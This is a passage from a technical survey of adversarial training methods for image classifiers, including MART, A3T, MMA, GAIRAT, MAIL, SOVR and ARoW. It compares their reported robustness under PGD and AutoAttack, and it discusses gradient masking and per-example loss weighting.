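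Pang and colleagues report better robustness after replacing KL with squared error, whereas Liu and Ojha report it after replacing squared error with KL. Both may be right, because their attacks, pairings and baselines differ, in which case neither divergence is better in general.

They also disagree about how much stability to train for. Pang and colleagues consider the usual objective too smooth, and Wang and colleagues want the network's internal representation to respond to perturbations. Wei and colleagues take the opposite view, that training should search harder for changes in the output distribution and flatten them. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, the median leading eigenvalue of $F$ was 0.3011 for TRADES and 0.1438 for standard adversarial training, which is puzzling because TRADES penalises this kind of sensitivity directly. Either the KL term smooths a network less than its critics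 assume, or this TRADES baseline was poorly trained. A sweep of $\beta$ under the same recipe would help separate the two explanations.

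## MART: weighting the loss toward misclassified examples

TRADES gives its pairing term the same weight on every image, whether or not the network classifies the clean version correctly. But an adversarial example is usually defined as a perturbed copy that the network gets wrong, made from an image that it gets right. That definition excludes images the network already mislabels, yet adversarial training perturbs them too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) investigated whether these images affect robustness differently from the rest. They used their findings to design a loss called MART, for "misclassification aware adversarial training".

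### The experiment on two subsets

The group trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The remaining 13%, about 6,500 images, formed the misclassified subset, and the group picked an equally large subset from the correctly classified images. They then retrained the same network several times, each time changing the treatment of one subset and handling all other images as before, and measured test accuracy under PGD-20.

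| Change to one subset | Effect if the subset is misclassified | Effect if the subset is correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation at all | Robustness drops sharply | Robustness drops slightly |
| Single-step attack instead of PGD-10 | Hardly any effect | Robustness tends to fall |
| KL pairing term added to the cross-entropy | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

Wang and colleagues concluded that, for misclassified images, the choice of training loss matters much more than the strength of the attack. These images still need to be perturbed, but a crude perturbation is enough. Wang and colleagues also concluded that a pairing term helps most on these images, and they based MART on this.

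The first network determined the two subsets, and a retrained network won't misclassify exactly the same images. The first subset is more safely described as the hard images than as the ones the retrained network gets wrong at any given moment.

### From three indicator functions to a loss

Let $h(x)$ be the class the network predicts, and let $x'$ be the perturbed copy that an ideal attack finds. The indicator $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a correctly classified image, Wang and colleagues count the ordinary robust error, $\mathbf 1(h(x')\ne y)$. For a misclassified image they add a second count, $\mathbf 1(h(x)\ne h(x'))$, which asks the network to give the same answer on both versions. They reason that getting the perturbed copy right may be too much to ask when the network can't classify the original. On a correctly classified image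 the second count would only duplicate the first, since $h(x)=y$. Both cases fit in one formula:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf 1\big(h(x_i')\ne y_i\big)+\mathbf 1\big(h(x_i)\ne h(x_i')\big)\,\mathbf 1\big(h(x_i)\ne y_i\big)\Big].$$

The added term equals 1 only if the attack changes the network's prediction from one wrong class to another. An attack on a misclassified image can succeed by leaving the image unchanged, so the network always misclassifies $x'$ too. In a two-class problem, the term is therefore always zero. The formula motivates the loss but doesn't prove that the loss improves robustness.

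Training needs a differentiable substitute for each of the three indicators:

- For $\mathbf 1(h(x')\ne y)$, a boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed copy. It adds $-\ln(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x'))$, a penalty on the strongest wrong class, to the usual $-\ln p_y(x')$.
- For $\mathbf 1(h(x)\ne h(x'))$, the KL divergence from TRADES.
- For $\mathbf 1(h(x)\ne y)$, the soft weight $1-p_y(x)$, which is large when the network gives the true class little probability on the clean image.

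The MART loss is then

$$-\ln p_y(x')-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Papers often abbreviate boosted cross-entropy to BCE, which elsewhere means binary cross-entropy. The most probable wrong class has probability at most $1-p_y(x')$, so the extra penalty is at most as large as the cross-entropy itself. With two classes the penalty equals the cross-entropy, so the total is twice the cross-entropy.

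MART's loss weights the boundary term by one minus the probability of the true class, so the term also applies to correctly classified images. A network that gives an image the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), with the true class first, classifies it correctly, and the weight is 0.60. With (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), it misclassifies the image, and the weight is 0.55. Two later papers, *Robust Alignment* and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), describe MART as adding the boundary term only on misclassified images, which is true of the indicators but not of the loss.

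MART's training loop stays close to that of standard adversarial training. PGD-10 maximizes the ordinary cross-entropy, and every term of the loss uses the resulting image. The attack therefore always pushes the prediction away from the true label, unlike the TRADES attack.

### The worked example

In the running example, the clean probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the perturbed ones are (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The boosted cross-entropy is $0.916+0.693=1.609$. The KL divergence is 0.208 and the soft weight is 0.30, so at $\lambda=6$ the pairing term adds $6\times0.30\times0.208=0.375$, for a total of 1.985.

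Now take an image that the network already gets wrong, with clean probabilities (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) and, after the attack, (0.10, 0.80, 0.10).

| | Clean image correct | Clean image misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted cross-entropy | 1.609 | 3.912 |
| KL divergence | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| Soft weight | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Pairing term at λ = 6 | 0.375 | 0.659 |
| MART loss | 1.985 | 4.571 |

The attack changes the second image's probabilities less, as measured by the KL divergence, but MART gives that image the larger pairing term. TRADES at $\beta=6$ would give the first image the larger term, 1.251 compared with 0.942 for the second. MART also weights pairing much less overall than TRADES does at the same nominal weight. On an image whose true class has probability 0.95, $\lambda=6$ acts like a weight of 0.3.

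Wang and colleagues deliberately let gradients flow through the soft weight. The network can therefore shrink the pairing term by becoming more confident in the true class on the clean image, so the weight acts as a mild label loss on clean images. MART has no other label loss on clean images. In the first example, the gradient on the clean image's correct logit is 0.18 for MART and 1.175 for TRADES at $\beta=6$, so both updates lower that logit, but MART's lowers it far less.

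On misclassified images, though, the KL term has a bad target. In the second example, it pulls the perturbed prediction toward (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), which is still wrong. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) object in *A3T* that TRADES reinforces incorrect predictions as much as correct ones, and that MART does too. MART's weighting arguably makes this worse, because the weight grows as the target gets worse. The boosted cross-entropy pulls the prediction toward the correct class instead, and in this example it is by far the larger term.

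### Reported results and ablations

Wang and colleagues reported the accuracy of the wide network WRN-34-10 under each attack at both the best and the last epoch of training. The Carlini–Wagner column shows its best-epoch accuracy under a PGD attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20, best epoch | PGD-20, last epoch | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
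| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% |

MART's lead over TRADES under PGD-20 is 4.2 points at the last epoch and 2.2 at the best one, so about half of the last-epoch lead comes from MART's robust accuracy falling less late in training. Early stopping gives the other methods much of that benefit. Gowal and colleagues recount that Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that standard adversarial training with early stopping could match the gains claimed for TRADES and MART.

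On a smaller network, apparently a ResNet-18, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20 and TRADES reached 50.25%, with nearly equal natural accuracy (83.07% and 82.90%). Both TRADES figures match those Zhang and colleagues published for $\beta=4$, which suggests that the baseline was taken from their paper rather than rerun. If so, differences in the training recipe may explain part of the five-point gap.

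The group also trained on 500,000 extra unlabelled images, using labels assigned by an ordinary classifier. With these images, a WRN-28-10 trained with MART reached 65.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 63.10% for robust self-training (RST), which Carmon and colleagues had built on the TRADES loss.

The ablations used a ResNet-18 with $\lambda=6$:

- Removing the KL term, the soft weight or both significantly lowered robustness. The soft weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80.
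- Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one lowered robustness from start to finish. Applying it to clean images led to severe overfitting late in training.
- Using KL instead of cross-entropy in the attack brought no benefit.
- Robustness was more stable than with TRADES as the weight varied from 0.5 to 50.

In another test, the group applied the weighted KL term to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robustness rose steadily with the percentage. They took this as support for treating misclassified images differently. This support is weak, because a test on randomly chosen images shows only that the term helps on average. All of these comparisons also used PGD-20, so they are only as reliable as that attack.

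### The re-tests: gradient masking

Wang and colleagues checked for gradient masking. PGD-20 lowered accuracy more than a single-step attack, and white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred ones. The gradient-estimating attack SPSA did no better than PGD, but SPSA had also failed to reveal the weakness of the logit-squeezed MNIST network.

The first two checks can miss masking as well. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied recent defences that generally passed such tests but still lost much of their accuracy under a better attack. They also deliberately built a masked network by combining single-step training, a large random start and heavily smoothed labels. Increasing the smoothing alone raised its accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to about 75%. MART doesn't use that recipe, and the effect mostly disappeared when they trained with ten attack steps,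 so their results don't count against MART itself.

Gowal and colleagues tested MART directly by training networks with the loss and attacking them with two kinds of AutoPGD and a multi-targeted attack, which tries the wrong classes in turn. They found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as PGD-20. The most extreme case was WRN-70-16, a very large network trained with extra unlabelled data, whose accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. In their comparison, MART matched TRADES when trained without extra data and did no better than standard adversarial training when extra data was added.

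One of the three MART networks that Wang and colleagues released, a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 unlabelled images, shows the same thing. Croce and Hein (2020) give its robust accuracy as 65.04% in the original report and 56.29% under AutoAttack, a drop of almost nine points. The released weights have 87.50% natural accuracy instead of the MART paper's 86.30%, so they may come from a different run, but that can't explain much of the drop. RobustBench gives the same 56.29% and lists no lower figure from any other attack.

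The released RST network, also a WRN-28-10, has 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.2 points above MART. This reverses the ranking in the paper's comparison, where MART was 1.9 points ahead.

Results for MART without extra data are patchier. Altinisik and colleagues measured 55.69% accuracy under AutoAttack for the released WRN-34-10. This is hard to believe, because the Carlini–Wagner attack in the 2020 MART paper had already brought a network of this type down to 54.58%, and AutoAttack is normally stronger. It would also put the network within 0.6 points of one trained on 500,000 additional images. For ResNet-18, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares a new method with four baselines, including MART. The best baseline has 48.40% under AutoAttack on what appears to be CIFAR-10, so MART has at most that. The 2020 paper reported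 55.57% under PGD-20.

MART's gradient masking is mild compared with that of logit pairing. Networks trained with MART are robust, keeping 56% or 60% accuracy under strong attacks, but MART's advantage over TRADES largely disappears under those attacks.

### Does the observation about misclassified examples survive?

Gowal's group tested the MART loss but did not repeat the experiment on the two subsets, so we can judge that experiment only by its design. Its first result, that leaving misclassified images unperturbed during training greatly reduces robustness, probably holds. The effect was large, and the networks were trained with plain cross-entropy on PGD-10 images. PGD-20 overstates the robustness of networks trained this way only modestly. The result is also a reason for caution about max-margin training, which fits misclassified images without perturbing them.

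*Robust Alignment* partly supports the second result, that a weak attack is enough for the hard images. It reports a similar finding for boundary images, though the network classified those images correctly.

MART depends on the third result, that a KL term helps most on misclassified images. This is the weakest of the results because the only evidence for it is PGD-20 accuracy, which a pairing term can raise by masking gradients.

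An experiment by Altinisik and colleagues also suggests that the weighting contributes less than the boosted cross-entropy. They ran the public MART code on WRN-34-10 with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the boosted version. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.27% at the best epoch and 52.22% at the last, slightly below the 56.40% and 53.16% that Wang's group had reported for TRADES. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the weighted KL term gave no advantage over TRADES, even under an attack that overstates MART's robustness.

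### Accuracy-aware training and other follow-ups

Altinisik's group also treats misclassified images differently, but their method, accuracy-aware adversarial training (A3T), does nearly the opposite of MART. An attack on the true label pushes a misclassified image further into the wrong region, and the group argues that fitting such extreme examples distorts the decision boundary and causes overfitting. A3T instead attacks the label the network currently predicts, then trains on the true label as usual. This moves misclassified images toward the boundary and changes nothing for correctly classified ones, since their predicted and true labels are the same.

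Suppose a linear classifier predicts "positive" when $x_1+x_2>1$. A positive example at (0.3, 0.4) has a score, $x_1+x_2-1$, of −0.3, so the classifier gets it wrong. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the standard attack moves the example to (0.2, 0.3), with a score of −0.5, while A3T moves it to (0.4, 0.5), with a score of −0.1. The paper proves that in a linear model the A3T copy is never further from the boundary than the standard one. It also acknowledges that a copy like this one is not adversarial, because the perturbation lowers the loss.

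On WRN-34-10, with ordinary cross-entropy for both methods, A3T had 88.98% natural accuracy and MART 84.24%. Under PGD-20, A3T was 1.7 points behind MART at the best epoch and 0.2 ahead at the last. Under AutoAttack, A3T kept 52.07% accuracy, a point less than the released TRADES network, which is a reasonable trade for about four points more natural accuracy. Part of the evidence is second-hand, because the row for standard adversarial training, over which the A3T group claims gains of about two points, repeats the MART paper's figures exactly.

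Like other methods, A3T loses robustness late in training. The A3T paper therefore concludes that the treatment of misclassified examples is not the main cause of robust overfitting. This conclusion limits both the paper's own explanation and the case for MART as a remedy.

Tack and colleagues add their pairing of two attacked copies to the MART loss, with $\lambda=6$. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorts training images into five groups and tracks their sizes during training. Correctly classified images form two groups, according to whether the attack fools the network. Misclassified images form three, according to whether the attack succeeds and how the network classifies the attacked copy. These groups separate cases that MART's soft weight does not distinguish, such as an image that stays in the same wrong class under attack and one that moves to a different wrong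 class.

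## Margin-based losses and per-example weights

MART gives hard images a larger pairing term. Other methods give each image its own perturbation budget or its own weight in the label loss. These methods are based on the idea that images near the decision boundary matter most, because an attacker can most easily change their predicted labels. Several of them appeared to be large advances when tested with PGD but were less robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

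### Max-margin adversarial training

Standard adversarial training uses one budget for every image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that this budget is too large for some images and too small for others. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, works with the input margin $d(x,y)$, the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. The ideal objective is

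$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d(x,y)\big)\;+\;c\sum_{\text{misclassified}}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big).$$

The first sum enlarges the margin of every correctly classified image until the margin reaches the ceiling $d_{\max}$. The second sum is the ordinary training loss on clean images.

The margin is the result of a search, so it has no obvious gradient with respect to the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation enlarges the margin. In the smooth one-pixel network from the discussion of ALP, for example, the correct logit leads by $2-\delta/2$, so the prediction flips at $\delta=4$. If a weight update changes the lead to $2.5-\delta/2$, the correct logit is ahead by 0.5 at $\delta=4$, and the boundary moves out to $\delta=5$.

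Training at a fixed budget of 8 computes the loss at $\delta=8$, where the correct logit trails by 2. An update that changes the lead to $1.5-0.4\delta$ cuts this deficit to 1.7. The loss falls, but the boundary moves closer, from 4 to 3.75. Ding and colleagues show that when the budget exceeds the input margin, fixed-budget training on the logit margin maximises an upper bound on the input margin, and raising that bound need not raise the margin itself. They also measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under Euclidean perturbations. After standard adversarial training, 37.8% had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

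Each training step goes as follows:

1. Split the batch into correctly classified and misclassified images.
2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with the budget stored for that image.
3. Search along the direction PGD found for the point where the true class has a probability of one half. Store the length of that perturbation as the image's new budget.
4. Discard the perturbed copy if its length exceeds $d_{\max}$.
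5. Update the weights using cross-entropy on the perturbed copies, on their clean originals at half that weight, and on the misclassified images without any perturbation.

Ding and colleagues added the clean images in step 5 because, without them, the loss around each image was so flat that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

With $d_{\max}=32/255$, the MMA network for CIFAR-10 reached 84.36% natural accuracy and 47.18% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The attack combined PGD from ten random starts with examples transferred from 31 other networks. Standard adversarial training scored 85.14% and 46.47%, and TRADES 84.92% and 52.92%. MMA did better than standard adversarial training at larger attack budgets, with 18.91% against 12.33% at 16/255, but TRADES was close to MMA there, at 18.23%. MMA was also much less sensitive to the choice of training budget. Standard adversarial training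 with a fixed budget of 24/255 fell to 10.90% natural accuracy, while MMA kept 84.36% with a ceiling of 32/255.

### Imbalanced gradients

The 47.18% was too high. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, June 2020) reported 41.51% robust accuracy for the released MMA network under AutoAttack, about three points below the 44.45% for standard adversarial training.

They traced part of the overestimate to the loss that many attacks maximise, the logit margin $z_{\max}-z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes. Its gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises $z_{\max}$ and one that lowers the correct class's logit $z_y$. If these point in opposite directions, the attack moves in the direction of the larger one.

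Suppose an image has one pixel, a perturbation budget of 2 levels and logits of (3, 0), with the correct class first. Near the clean image, raising the pixel by one level lowers the correct logit by 1 and the rival logit by 0.5. This increases the margin loss, so PGD raises the pixel and ends at $\delta=2$ with logits of (1, −1), where the network is still correct. Lowering the pixel raises the rival logit slowly at first and then steeply, and at $\delta=-2$ the logits are (3.5, 4), so the network is wrong. An attack that only tried to raise the rival logit would have lowered the pixel and succeeded.

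Ma and colleagues built their margin decomposition attack on this observation. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack maximises only one of the margin loss's two terms, alternating between them from one restart to the next. It then maximises the full margin loss. They ran it on 17 published CIFAR-10 defences, and on six of them it lowered accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best earlier untargeted attack.

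| Defence | Distinctive feature | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | Trains on adversarially altered labels | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | Attacks internal features and smooths labels | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral training | Perturbs labels as well as images | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible training | Stops each attack at a loss threshold | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
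| MMA | Stops each attack at the boundary | 47.96% | 43.82% | 41.51% |
| JARN-AT1 | Shapes the gradient to resemble an image | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% |

The drop in accuracy relative to PGD overstates the new attack's contribution, because other existing attacks had already found much of the weakness. Compared with the best of those, the new attack lowered accuracy by a further 2.04 points (JARN-AT1) to 6.41 points (sensible training), with a drop of 2.57 for MMA. An ensemble that included the new attack beat AutoAttack by at most 0.40 points on any defence. The study is therefore more useful for explaining why simple attacks fail than for replacing AutoAttack.

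Label smoothing seems to be one cause of the imbalance. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their attack stayed near 44.6%. They suggest that MMA has a similar effect because it moves the boundary away from the nearest class until all the wrong classes are about equally distant, but no experiment isolated this cause. It also can't explain why MMA is less robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. A plausible reason is that MMA trains on clean versions of misclassified images, which was harmful in the MART experiments.

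### GAIRAT: weights from the number of attack steps

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), by Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues, gives every image the same perturbation budget but weights images differently in the loss. They found that even large networks could not fit all the adversarial examples in their training data, and concluded that a network should use its limited capacity on "attackable" images near the decision boundary rather than on the many "guarded" images that PGD cannot make it misclassify.

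Measuring the distance to the boundary exactly is expensive, so GAIRAT uses a count that the training attack supplies for free. As PGD takes its $K$ steps, the algorithm counts the steps at which the network still classifies the image correctly. This count, $\kappa$, sets the weight

$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big],$$

which multiplies the cross-entropy on the perturbed image after normalisation within the batch. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. At $\kappa=3$ the weight is 0.98, at $\kappa=5$ it is 0.5, and at $\kappa=7$ it is 0.02. An image that survives all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005, some 22,000 times less than the hardest images. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns back into standard adversarial training. In the main ResNet-18 experiments,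 the weights were all equal for the first 30 epochs, because the boundary means little before the network has learned anything.

The step count is a crude measure of distance to the decision boundary. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the budget on the fourth step. A count of seven therefore reflects how long PGD searched inside the budget rather than how far away the boundary is. If the shape of the loss surface keeps PGD from finding an adversarial example, the count is high and the image gets almost no weight, even if a better attack could cause a misclassification.

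On a WRN-32-10, the results looked excellent:

| Method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD, 40 steps and 5 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |

Jingfeng Zhang's group saw the gain of nearly six points in robust accuracy, with a loss of one point in natural accuracy, as a challenge to the idea of an inherent trade-off between the two. They also conceded that GAIRAT "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks".

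### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a modified PGD. They multiplied the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, before computing the cross-entropy that the attack maximises. Of the constants they tried, from 0.01 to 100, 10 lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under attack the most.

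| Method | PGD-20, reported | PGD-20, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The rescaled attack cut GAIRAT's accuracy by almost ten points, to below the 46.73% of standard training. On the standard network, the rescaled attack was weaker than the ordinary one. More attack steps would not have revealed the problem, since even PGD with 200 small steps had barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

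Hitaj and colleagues explain that rescaling restores a strong gradient. That can't be the whole reason, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The gradient's direction probably matters more. The cross-entropy gradient pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its probability. With ten classes, a correct logit of 0.5, a rival at 0.4 and the other eight at 0, the rival's probability is 0.134 and the other eight share 0.718, so about 84% of the upward push goes to classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the rival's probability to 0.259 and reduces the other eight's share to 0.038, so 87% of the push goes to the rival, the class the attacker needs to raise.

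Flat logits misdirect an ordinary cross-entropy attack without making the network harder to fool. Rescaling the logits corrects this, as does any attack that targets the gap between the correct class and one rival. In the earlier vanishing-gradient problem, the logits were instead too large, and the attacker had to scale them down.

Other groups found even larger drops under AutoAttack. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that GAIRAT with ResNet-18 had 56.29% accuracy under PGD and 32.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.16% and 48.57% for standard training. On a WRN-34-10, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim) reports 67.27% and 46.41% for GAIRAT, compared with 57.50% and 53.98% for standard training. However, Hitaj and colleagues note that a GAIRAT network trained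 with extra pseudo-labelled images had 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the released RST network.

### Why the weights backfire

Gao and colleagues found that about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2, so the network learned little from most of its data. They also found that the 20% of images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the 20% most vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. GAIRAT may therefore give little weight to an image that is safe under the training attack but that another attack could easily cause the network to misclassify.

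*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) examined the logit margin, the gap between the correct logit and its strongest rival, on perturbed training images. Under standard adversarial training, the margins formed two peaks, one near zero for hard images and one further out for easy images. MMA, MART, GAIRAT and MAIL, a later weighting method, produced a single sharp peak near zero. The weights had let the easy images move toward the boundary without moving the hard ones away from it.

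### Repairs to the weighting

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaces the step count with a continuous measure, in a method called MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning). The probabilistic margin is the probability of the true class minus that of its strongest rival. In the version that Kanai and colleagues tested, the network computes this margin on the perturbed image, and the weight is

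$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-b)\big),$$

with $\gamma$ and $b$ chosen by the user. The worked example has a margin of $0.40-0.50=-0.10$. With $\gamma=10$ and $b=0$, its weight would be 0.73, while an image with a margin of 0.6 would have a weight of 0.002. This removes the dependence on PGD's path but still almost ignores the easy images. MAIL's inventors claimed better results than earlier methods whichever basic loss they combined it with. In Kanai and colleagues' test with cross-entropy, it kept 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, compared with 48.0% for standard training.

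Gao and colleagues' locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) makes several perturbed copies of each image with different attacks, such as PGD and Carlini–Wagner. It weights each copy by how strongly it fools the network, without comparing different images. If the weights for an image add up to less than a fixed minimum, the clean image gets the difference as its weight, so no image drops out of training.

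LRAT recovered the lost robustness but went no further. With ResNet-18, it had 48.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 48.57% for standard training, and with WRN-32-10 it had 46.13% against 46.21%. Its gains of almost two points under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack. (Both wide networks scored lower than the smaller ResNet-18 ones, which is unusual and suggests that the wide networks were poorly trained.)

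### Changing the loss for hard images

Kanai and colleagues argue that increasing an example's weight does little to enlarge its margin. They analysed a single image whose logits start at zero and follow the gradient freely. After a long time $t$, the logit margin under cross-entropy with weight $w$ and $K$ classes is roughly $\ln(Kwt)$. Multiplying the weight by ten therefore adds only $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the margin, however long training lasts.

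They propose a different loss for hard images, the one-versus-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}\ln\big(1+e^{z_k}\big).$$

On the perturbed image of the worked example, the loss equals $\ln(1.25\times6\times2)=2.708$, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.916. In the same analysis, the margin grows like $2\ln(wt)$, so it eventually becomes twice as large as with cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In CIFAR-10 training, it was 1.87 times as large at the last epoch.

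For a model to be robust, its logit margin has to be large relative to how fast the logits change with the pixels. A larger margin alone is not enough, since multiplying all the logits by ten enlarges the margin without making the model more robust. Kanai and colleagues estimated this relative margin from gradient norms and found that their method left fewer vulnerable images than standard training, though gradients at single points give only a rough estimate.

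The full method, SOVR, applies the new loss to the hardest images in each batch, such as the hardest 40%, and cross-entropy to the others. TSOVR replaces the clean label loss in TRADES with the same mixture. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. It also includes EWAT, which gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
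|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| EWAT | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TSOVR | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

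MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL score well below uniformly weighted cross-entropy in every column. EWAT matches it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and beats it by two points on SVHN, but still scores below TRADES there. The deficits may be somewhat overstated, because Kanai and colleagues chose each network's best epoch by its accuracy under PGD-10, which tends to favour epochs with misleading gradients.

SOVR beats standard training by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and TSOVR beats TRADES by 0.4 to 1.4. These gains are modest but mostly larger than the spread between runs. It is less clear that they come from singling out hard images. On CIFAR-10, SOVR worked best when it applied the new loss to 40% of the images, and applying it to all of them caused overfitting. But when Kanai and colleagues combined TSOVR with adversarial weight perturbation, they chose to apply the new loss to every image and reached 56.4%, compared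 with 55.6% for TRADES with the same perturbation. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the loss itself.

### Weighting the pairing term

Yang and colleagues leave the label loss uniform and weight the pairing term in TRADES. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{smooth}}\big(p(x),y\big)+2\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

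where the first term is a cross-entropy with a smoothed label. The weight depends on the true class's probability on the perturbed image, whereas MART uses the clean one. At their setting of $\lambda=3$, the pairing term in the worked example is $6\times0.60\times0.208\approx0.75$, compared with 1.25 for TRADES at $\beta=6$ and 0.375 for MART. Images that the attack barely affects get little pressure to become more stable.

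The weight comes from a bound on robust error for any number of classes, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over to their loss because, like TRADES, it uses a KL term. They also derived a bound that suggests weighting by $p_y(x)$, the opposite of MART's $1-p_y(x)$, and the resulting method clearly outperformed MART. This casts further doubt on the idea that the pairing term should concentrate on misclassified images.

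With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| TRADES with smoothed labels | 86.33% | 57.45% | 54.66% |
| ARoW without smoothed labels | 86.83% | 58.34% | 55.01% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

ARoW is the best evidence that a per-example weight can beat a uniform one under AutoAttack. With smoothed labels in both methods, the weight adds 0.5 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of natural accuracy. The gain is also largest on the least robust images, as intended. Yang and colleagues grouped test images by how confidently a standard adversarially trained network classified their perturbed copies. Under PGD-10, the number of robust images rose by 12.6% in the least robust group and by 0.1% in the most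 robust one. ARoW's accuracy under Square Attack was 63.50%, well above its accuracy under gradient attacks, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

The advantage is small, though, and depends on the comparison. With a WRN-28-10 and 500,000 extra images, ARoW had 60.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 60.96% for HAT, which uses helper examples instead of weights. The reported gains for ARoW and SOVR also come from the groups that proposed the methods. RAAT, from 2026, weakens the attack on images near the boundary, nearly the opposite of GAIRAT, which gives them more weight.

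## Penalties on input gradients, Jacobians and curvature

Most of the losses covered so far need perturbed copies of the training images, and searching for those copies takes up most of the training time. Other methods penalize the slope and curvature of the loss around each clean image, with a short search or none. These methods need less computation, but for years they either gave much less robustness than adversarial training or had received little careful testing.

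### The Taylor argument

Write $\ell(x)$ for the cross-entropy on an image, $g$ for its gradient with respect to the pixels, and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, called the Hessian. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

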